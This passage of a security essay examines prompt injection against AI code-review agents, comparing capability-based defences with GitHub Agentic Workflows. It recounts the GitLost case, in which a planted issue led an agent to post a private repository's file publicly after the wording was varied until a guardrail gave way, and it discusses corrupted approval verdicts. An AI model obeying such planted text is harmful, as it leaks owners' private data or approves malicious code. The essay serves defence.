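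Karp was criticising a chatbot's explanation of the problem, not any of these systems. The last point seems too strong for an agent with very narrow permissions, because if the agent may use only one resource, an attacker gains nothing by naming another. The objection is stronger when a policy permits more than the task needs. Attacks still succeeded against CapScope because some permissions were wider than the subtask needed, and because planted text could influence which permissions a helper received within the overall limit.

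### When the task is to judge a stranger's code

AgentCap could limit a reviewer agent to one review on one pull request. But like ScopeGate, it would have to permit both approval and rejection, and it can't check whether the agent chose the right one.

DelegateGuard has the same limit. The reasoning behind Proposition 1 shows why, although Tran-Truong and colleagues apply it only to secrets. If a misleading review replaces an honest one while the holder, purpose, labels, operation and destination stay the same, a monitor that doesn't examine the text has to treat the two reviews alike.

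With CaMeL, the quarantined model would read the pull request and return a verdict, which the interpreter would label as derived from a stranger's text. The policy would then either block every verdict or need an exception that lets the stranger influence the result, as with full provenance tracking. CaMeL would still stop the stranger from adding steps to the plan, such as publishing a release.

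Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, measured attacks of this kind, which corrupt a task instead of replacing it. In one example, a buyer's evidence in a dispute includes a false statement that the order qualifies for a refund of $1,074.99, when the platform's record allows $899.99. The agent is supposed to issue a refund, so the call looks normal. Across five models, these attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time without a defence and 15.4% with one that checked tool calls against a policy. Zhang and colleagues also point out that labels like CaMeL's show where a claim came from, but not whether it is true.

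In 31 of the 90 cases, the agent maintains an open-source repository and the attacker is an outside contributor. This is close to code review, but every case includes a record or procedure that settles the question, such as the platform's order record in the refund example. A reviewer can check a contributor's claim about test results this way, but it usually has no such record of whether new code is safe, because the review is meant to determine that.

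None of the three main systems has a published test on reviews of real pull requests. DelegateGuard's simulated review comes closest, but it measured whether the agent leaked a secret, not whether it approved bad code. AgentCap's results come from banking, travel and office tasks, in which the user's request often states or points to the correct recipient. These results are good evidence that checks outside the model can stop many unauthorised tool calls, but they don't show how many useful reviews the same checks would let through, or how often a reviewer would miss a planted flaw.

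The simulations also leave out the machine a reviewer runs on. That omission is the main reason AgentDojo and InjecAgent missed most of the attacks that succeeded in Isbarov and colleagues' live tests. AgentCap and DelegateGuard, like ScopeGate, work only if every action goes through their checks, so an operator would also have to isolate the reviewer's shell or remove any tokens it could reach.

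## Review agents without write access, and the verdict they still give

GitHub has built several of these ideas into GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs on ordinary runners. Maintainers describe an agent's task in plain language in a Markdown file, with settings at the top, and a compiler turns the file into a standard workflow. The product appeared in February 2026, according to *‘GitLost’ Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*. GitHub (2026) announced a public preview on 11 June, and the product is now generally available.

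GitHub's engineers assume in *Under the hood* that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, and will abuse the channels it is allowed to use. They therefore give the agent no write access by default. It can only propose a change, which a separate program checks and carries out, an arrangement called a staged write.

### One pull request from start to finish

Suppose a stranger opens a pull request on a public project that uses Agentic Workflows to post reviews as comments. According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, only people with write access can start the workflow by default, so a maintainer asks for the review.

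Software then cleans the text that goes into the prompt, but it does not remove instructions written in ordinary English. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes how the software disables mentions of other users, turns HTML tags into plain text, strips control characters and removes links to sites that the operator hasn't listed. It also cuts text off at half a megabyte or 65,000 lines, which limits the bill from a single junk pull request.

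Another filter screens items by source instead of content, so an attacker can't get past it by rewording. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, explains that the filter gives each item a trust level. Merged code ranks highest, followed by content from the project's owners, members and collaborators, then content from other contributors, then content from people with no history on the project. The operator sets a minimum level, and the agent's GitHub tools return nothing below it. GitHub says the default minimum in public repositories admits only the top two levels.

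This filter fits code review badly. GitHub Next recommends that review agents see only merged content, but the agent has to read a stranger's pull request before it is merged. The operator can lower the minimum level for the whole workflow, or a maintainer can raise one pull request's level with a label or an emoji reaction. The second choice is narrower because other strangers' comments stay hidden. But raising the level makes the software trust the stranger's text without making that text any safer to read, and a maintainer may do it without looking closely.

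The agent runs in a container, which isolates it from other programs on the runner. It has a read-only GitHub token and, by default, none of the project's secrets. A separate proxy holds the key for the agent's model and forwards its requests to the model provider. A gateway holds the credentials for other tools and runs those tools in their own containers. A firewall blocks connections to sites the operator hasn't listed.

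In Comment and Control, Copilot's agent had found secrets in other programs on the same machine. Here the isolation keeps the agent from reaching those programs, so it can't get their secrets unless an operator chooses to pass one in. As a practical compromise, the software lets the agent see much of the machine's file system, because coding agents need compilers and other programs already on the runner. It makes most of the file system read-only and covers selected folders with empty ones. GitHub also warns against relying on the proxy to check which program inside the agent's container is calling it. A misled agent can't steal the model key, but it could still run up charges.

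When the agent calls the tool for posting a comment, the tool checks that the request has the right form and adds it to a file, without posting anything to GitHub. Later jobs receive the file after the agent has finished.

One of those jobs, which operators can adjust or turn off, runs a second agent. It usually runs on the same AI product as the first, with instructions to look for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy breaches. It can't write to GitHub and returns only a pass or a fail, and a fail ends the run. But the second agent also reads the original prompt, so text that misled the first agent may mislead this one too. Operators can add conventional scanners at the same point.

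The last job has write access. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft dated 1 October, requires it to handle each proposal in this order:

1. Check that the request has the right form.
2. Check that the agent hasn't asked for more actions of this type than the operator allows.
3. Clean the text.
4. Remove links to sites that aren't on the operator's list, if there is one.
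5. If the request names another repository, check that the operator has listed it.
6. Replace placeholders for items that didn't exist when the agent wrote the request.
7. Send the request to GitHub.

A failure in any of the first six steps stops the request. The job should also have only the permissions its actions need, so a job that creates issues can't change pull requests. If everything passes, the review appears as a comment, normally with a footer that links to the run that produced it.

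### How close this comes to object capabilities

GitHub's *Security Architecture* calls access tokens "imported capabilities" because they limit what each component can do to the outside world. But anyone who copies a token can use it. The design is strong because it keeps powerful tokens away from the agent. The table compares the design with the seven properties that Miller and colleagues listed; the judgements are an interpretation of GitHub's documents.

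| Property | In Agentic Workflows |
|---|---|
| A. No designation without authority | Only where trusted software chooses the target |
| B. New programs get their own separate authority | Yes, for each job and container |
| C. Each program manages the authority it holds | Partly: permissions belong to jobs, but the operator manages them |
| D. No ambient authority | For writes, largely; for reads, the same credential serves every request |
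| E. A resource can hold and use authority | Yes: the proxy and the tool gateway do |
| F. Control over who can pass authority to whom | Largely: the agent has no write credential to pass on |
| G. Control over resources that appear during a run | Yes, through placeholders |

The design comes closest to a capability when the agent comments on the pull request that started the run. By default, the write job takes the pull request's number from GitHub's record of the event and ignores any number the agent supplies, so planted text can't redirect the comment. An operator can remove this protection with a setting that lets the agent choose the target.

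Even then, the write job's token can write to every pull request in the repository, because GitHub doesn't limit that permission to a single one. The software in the write job restricts the job to one pull request. A bug in that software would expose the rest, although an attacker would have to exploit it through the agent's recorded requests.

To read a repository, the agent gives its name, and the gateway checks that name against the operator's settings before using its own token. GitHub's *gh-aw-mcpg*, the gateway's documentation, says the operator can list single repositories, every repository under one owner, or everything the token can reach. The rules for writing to other repositories are stricter, requiring exact names and allowing none by default.

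The specification also describes a confused deputy problem like Hardy's. A program with a GitHub token has to find a given repository's folder on the runner, and it may identify the folder by a name recorded inside it. The agent can write to those folders, so a misled agent could make one folder look like another. GitHub's software now looks first at a list of folders fixed when the workflow was compiled, and checks the destination against the operator's allowlist before it sends anything. GitHub accepts that some risk remains.

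Another rule addresses a weakness like the one at Cline, where an untrusted job could leave files for a trusted one. Agents can keep notes in a cache between runs, and the specification gives each trust level its own copy. Notes can pass from more trusted runs to less trusted ones, but not the other way. Operators still have to separate the ordinary caches their build jobs use.

### GitLost

A staged write controls what an agent changes, but an agent can also do harm with what it reads. *GitLost* (Levi, 6 July 2026) describes how the security firm Noma used a public issue to get an agent in GitHub Agentic Workflows to publish a file from a private repository.

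The workflow ran when an issue in a public repository was assigned. It read the issue's title and body and could post a comment in reply. It also had read access to the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Levi's team opened an issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive. After an automated process assigned it, the agent fetched the introductory file from one public and one private repository and posted both in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but Levi varied the wording until the model complied.

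The evidence comes from Noma's own test repositories. It shows that this set-up can leak, but not how many organisations use it or whether anyone else has exploited it.

The attack resembles Hardy's compiler more than most prompt injections do, because an outsider named a file they had no right to open and a program opened it with its own authority. Checks on writing could do little to stop it. The operator had allowed the agent to comment, the comment went to the right issue, and a project's introductory file usually contains no token for a scanner to recognise. Tran-Truong and colleagues' Proposition 1, about monitors that ignore a message's contents, applies to this kind of permitted public comment.

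According to *‘GitLost’ Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi attributes the leak to a mismatch between the agent's permissions, which covered a whole organisation, and its input, which came from anyone who could open an issue.

Narrower permissions would have prevented the leak. The agent was answering an issue in one public repository, so it needed only to read that repository and post one comment. With a token limited to that repository, the model could have followed every planted instruction and still had no private file to publish. GitHub says that a workflow needs a personal access token to read other repositories, so an operator has to add that extra access. Developers once needed such a token just to run these workflows, but *GitHub Agentic Workflows*, a news listing, reports that GitHub's built-in token now works instead.

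An operator could also keep the broad token and list only the public repository in the gateway's settings. This would also have stopped Levi's attack, as long as every request went through the gateway. The narrow token is safer because it grants no wider access even if a request gets past the gateway's check.

Either restriction takes away something teams want. In GitHub's announcement of the public preview, Alex Devka of the car retailer Carvana praises the product for handling changes that span several repositories, which an agent that can see only one repository can't do. For teams that need broad access, Noma also recommends limiting what the agent can post in public, according to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026). InfoQ quotes technology executive Vijendra Malhotra, who advises treating everything in a private repository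 that an agent can reach as "one well-crafted issue away from public".

Noma told GitHub about the problem before publishing and proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. When The Next Web's *'GitLost'* appeared, GitHub had not added the note or answered questions from the news site The Register.

Opinions differ on whether this was a flaw in GitHub's product. Levi calls it a critical vulnerability. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* puts more of the blame on a workflow with too many permissions, while noting that the guardrail "could be talked around". The second reading explains the leak better, because a narrower token would have made the guardrail unnecessary. But GitHub's product let an operator combine broad access to private repositories with public replies, and GitHub could have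 blocked that combination or warned about it.

GitHub's software has since moved in that direction. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* says the software labels data from private repositories but can't yet stop it from leaking to others. By October, the specification listed leaks from private to public repositories as a separate threat, with a default guard against them. GitHub's *feat* (2026), a code change merged six days after Noma's disclosure, lets operators turn such protections off for all tools or selected ones. The compiler's strict mode, on by default, rejects workflows that do this. With strict mode off, the compiler only warns the operator.

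According to the specification, the default guard applies to private workflows, but Noma's workflow ran in a public repository, so an operator with a similar set-up would be unwise to rely on the guard alone. Limiting the token works regardless of how GitHub classifies the workflow.

### When Copilot's approval counts

The agent in GitLost had more access than its task required. A reviewer that approves code differs because its task is to give a verdict that others act on.

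Since September 2026, a Copilot approval can count towards the approvals a project requires before merging a change. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* describes the feature, which is in public preview on paid plans from Pro upwards.

Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. By default, this assessment is advisory and doesn't count towards required approvals unless an administrator allows it to. An enterprise can keep Copilot's approvals from counting anywhere or let its organisations decide. An organisation can turn the setting on or off for all its repositories, select particular ones, or leave the choice to each repository's administrators. Repository administrators can also choose which file paths Copilot may approve.

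Path-based control lets a project accept automated approval only where a mistake would do little damage. The project might allow it for documentation but not for instruction files or workflow files that run with the project's secrets. But this is another list fixed in advance, and a file's path doesn't show how dangerous a change to it is. For example, a malicious edit to the installation guide could send users to the wrong package.

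If someone adds commits after Copilot has approved, GitHub dismisses the approval, and the project can ask for a new review. Otherwise, an author could submit harmless code, wait for approval and then add a back door. The rule limits each approval to the version Copilot reviewed, much as capability designs recommend narrow grants of authority, but it doesn't make that approval more reliable.

Each new review also gives an attacker another chance at approval. Suppose Copilot wrongly approved a malicious change in 1% of reviews, and each review was independent. If it reviewed 50 slightly different versions, the chance of at least one wrong approval would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. A maintainer would probably notice one author submitting 50 versions, but might not notice if they came from several accounts.

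The harm from a wrong approval depends on the project's other rules. If the project requires one approval and Copilot's counts, a corrupted verdict meets the requirement by itself, although someone with write access, or an automated process they have set up, still has to merge the change. If the project requires two approvals, a person has to approve as well, but that person will see Copilot's favourable assessment and may read the code less carefully because of it.

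### Why narrower access cannot repair a verdict

A reviewer agent that can only return "approve" or "reject" for one pull request can't publish a private file or change another project, but an attacker can still turn its rejection into an approval.

Removing authority works when the harmful action lies outside the task. Answering an issue didn't require posting a private file, so the operator could have prevented that without affecting a useful reply. But approving code is the reviewer's task. The operator can't remove only the power to approve bad code, because the agent uses the same power to approve good code, and nobody knows whether code is good or bad until someone has reviewed it.

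A staged write doesn't solve this. The write job can confirm that there is only one verdict, that it is one of two permitted words and that it applies to the right pull request, but a corrupted approval passes these checks just as an honest one does. The attacker only needs to influence which of two permitted actions the program takes, as in Rajani and colleagues' branch example. GitHub's specification lists the general problem among the remaining risks of prompt injection, describing it as content that looks legitimate and stays within every limit but is wrong for the situation.

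The write job could catch a wrong verdict only by reviewing the code itself, and any language model it used would read the same untrusted text. A second model may still catch some errors, particularly if it comes from a different developer, but it can't guarantee a correct verdict in the way that withholding a write token guarantees that the review agent can't use one.

Better detection of planted instructions wouldn't be enough either, because studies have found that a submission can sway a model's verdict without them.

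An operator can, however, decide what effect the verdict has. An approval can trigger a merge, count towards one, or only appear in a comment. Giving the approval less effect reduces the damage from a corrupted verdict, but it also returns some of the work to people or other software.

### Safeguards and their costs

In Agentic Workflows, an operator can require a named person to approve the write job before it runs. GitHub's own infrastructure enforces the wait, so the agent can't bypass it, and the automated checks run first. Approval works well for stopping posts that are obviously out of place, but poorly for catching a corrupted verdict. The agent's review will look plausible on its own, and the approver has to read the code to find out whether it is right.

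A project can instead require a person to approve the code itself, whatever the agent concludes. This gives the strongest protection for the verdict, because the merge no longer depends on the model's judgement alone, but it also takes the most work. Datadog receives nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, and spending ten minutes on each would occupy about 40 people full time. According to GitHub's specification, manual approval creates bottlenecks and defeats the purpose of automation. People also get tired and approve things without reading them, as CaMeL's developers warned about requests for permission. Requiring human approval only for sensitive files reduces the work, but somebody then has to decide which files are sensitive and keep the list up to date.

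Advisory-only review, Copilot's default, lets the agent comment but gives its verdict no formal weight, so a corrupted verdict can't satisfy a merge rule. Maintainers still get the agent's list of possible bugs, but the project loses the time it would have saved by letting the agent approve routine changes. GitHub objects in its specification that banning all writes would reduce agents to advisers, but that seems a modest loss for code review, since reviewers mostly produce advice.

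A review agent without write access can still give misleading advice. In Isbarov and colleagues' live tests, attacks on the verdict still worked after the researchers removed the agent's shell, and a maintainer in a hurry may follow a favourable comment almost as readily as a formal approval. Advisory review therefore protects a project only to the extent that its maintainers still review code themselves. A small project that adopted an agent because nobody had time for reviews would gain little from removing the agent's write access.

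A project can also load instruction files only from its trusted branch, as Anthropic's component already does for the main CLAUDE.md, so that a stranger's pull request can't supply the rules for its own review. This closes the entry point that worked on the most models in the live tests, and it adds almost no burden to ordinary pull requests. But when someone proposes a genuine change to the instructions, the agent reviews it under the old rules, and the maintainers can't see the new ones at work until they merge them or test them elsewhere. Somebody also has to keep track of every type of file that the agent's software treats as guidance. Attackers can still plant instructions in descriptions and code.

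The same idea extends to filtering other content by author. An agent that sees the diff but no comments from strangers is less likely to read hostile text. It also misses useful information, such as a first-time user's bug report that explains why the change is necessary. If a maintainer uses a label to let one item through, the item's author must not be able to edit it afterwards. RyotaK found that Claude Code Action allowed such edits.

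Conventional automated checks, such as compiling the program, running its tests, and scanning the code for known mistakes or exposed passwords, don't depend on a language model. GitHub recommends ordinary workflows over agents for builds, tests and deployments because the workflows do the same thing each time. A comment that claims the code is safe has no effect on a test. If the project requires these checks to pass before merging, a favourable review from a misled agent can't override a failure.

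These checks find only what somebody has written them to find. For example, the code with the timing flaw in Isbarov and colleagues' test of corrupted verdicts accepted the right token and refused the wrong ones, so a normal test of its results would pass. A scanner could catch the flaw if somebody wrote a rule for it, but a broad rule will also flag harmless comparisons that a maintainer then has to check.

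A stranger's code can attack the runner directly, so the project has to run its tests in a job without secrets or write access. It also has to watch for pull requests that weaken the tests along with the code. Tests and scanners need maintenance and runner time, but many projects already run both, so adding them to an agent's review takes fewer extra resources than any other safeguard. They still miss unfamiliar flaws, which are the ones a project would most want a careful reviewer to catch.
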